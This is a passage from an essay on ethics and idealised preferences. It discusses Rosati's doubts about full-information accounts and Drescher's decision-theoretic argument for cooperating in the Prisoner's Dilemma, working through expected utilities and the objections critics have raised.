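Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have enough personality to prefer one. Norlin thinks she shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, and notes that her arguments apply to knowing *everything* about one's options. An account that asked what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing might avoid Rosati's objections. But someone would have to say what she is capable of knowing, and how much she could learn before becoming a different person.

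### Drescher's argument

Even if a person's utilities need no revision, morality may require her to pursue them differently than she otherwise would. Gary Drescher tries to derive such requirements from decision theory, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. The table gives one player's utilities, and the other player's are the same with the roles exchanged.

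| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting is better, so a causal decision theorist defects. Drescher holds that an act can also be a means to something it doesn't cause, if that thing would hold were one to perform the act. He calls these links "subjunctive", and Naturalism.org's review of *Good and Real* reports his conclusion that it can be rational to act for the sake of states of affairs one knows already obtain. If two players reason alike, each can then regard her own cooperation as a means to the other's. Let q be the probability that they make the same choice. If she counts this link, her expected utilities are

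- cooperating: 3q
- defecting: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

and she should cooperate if q is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Drescher generalises this into a rational basis for the golden rule and for Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Muehlhauser and Helm call the attempt impressive, although they do not favour a Kantian view of ethics.

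Other readers have been more doubtful. One LessWrong participant could not see why the subjunctive relation should be more than a correlation unless it was equivalent to causation. Someone who had talked with Drescher at length thought he was trying to get far too much "ought" from decision theory. The argument also seems weaker for people whose reasoning has little in common, since defecting is worth 3 and cooperating only 1.5 when q is ½.

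Even if the argument succeeds completely, it still starts from the numbers in the table. It therefore supports what Muehlhauser had in mind in the 2012 exchange, a single correct response to utilities that humans supply. If a player cared about the other's payoff as much as her own, her utilities would be 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one of them cooperated and 2 for mutual defection. She would then cooperate without needing Drescher's argument. An observer who sees her cooperate can't tell whether she cares about the other player or is selfish and accepts the argument. Her adviser needs to know which is true if he wants to predict whether she would enjoy seeing the stranger receive a gift. The more cooperation Drescher's argument can justify for selfish people, the less he can learn about what she wants from seeing her cooperate.
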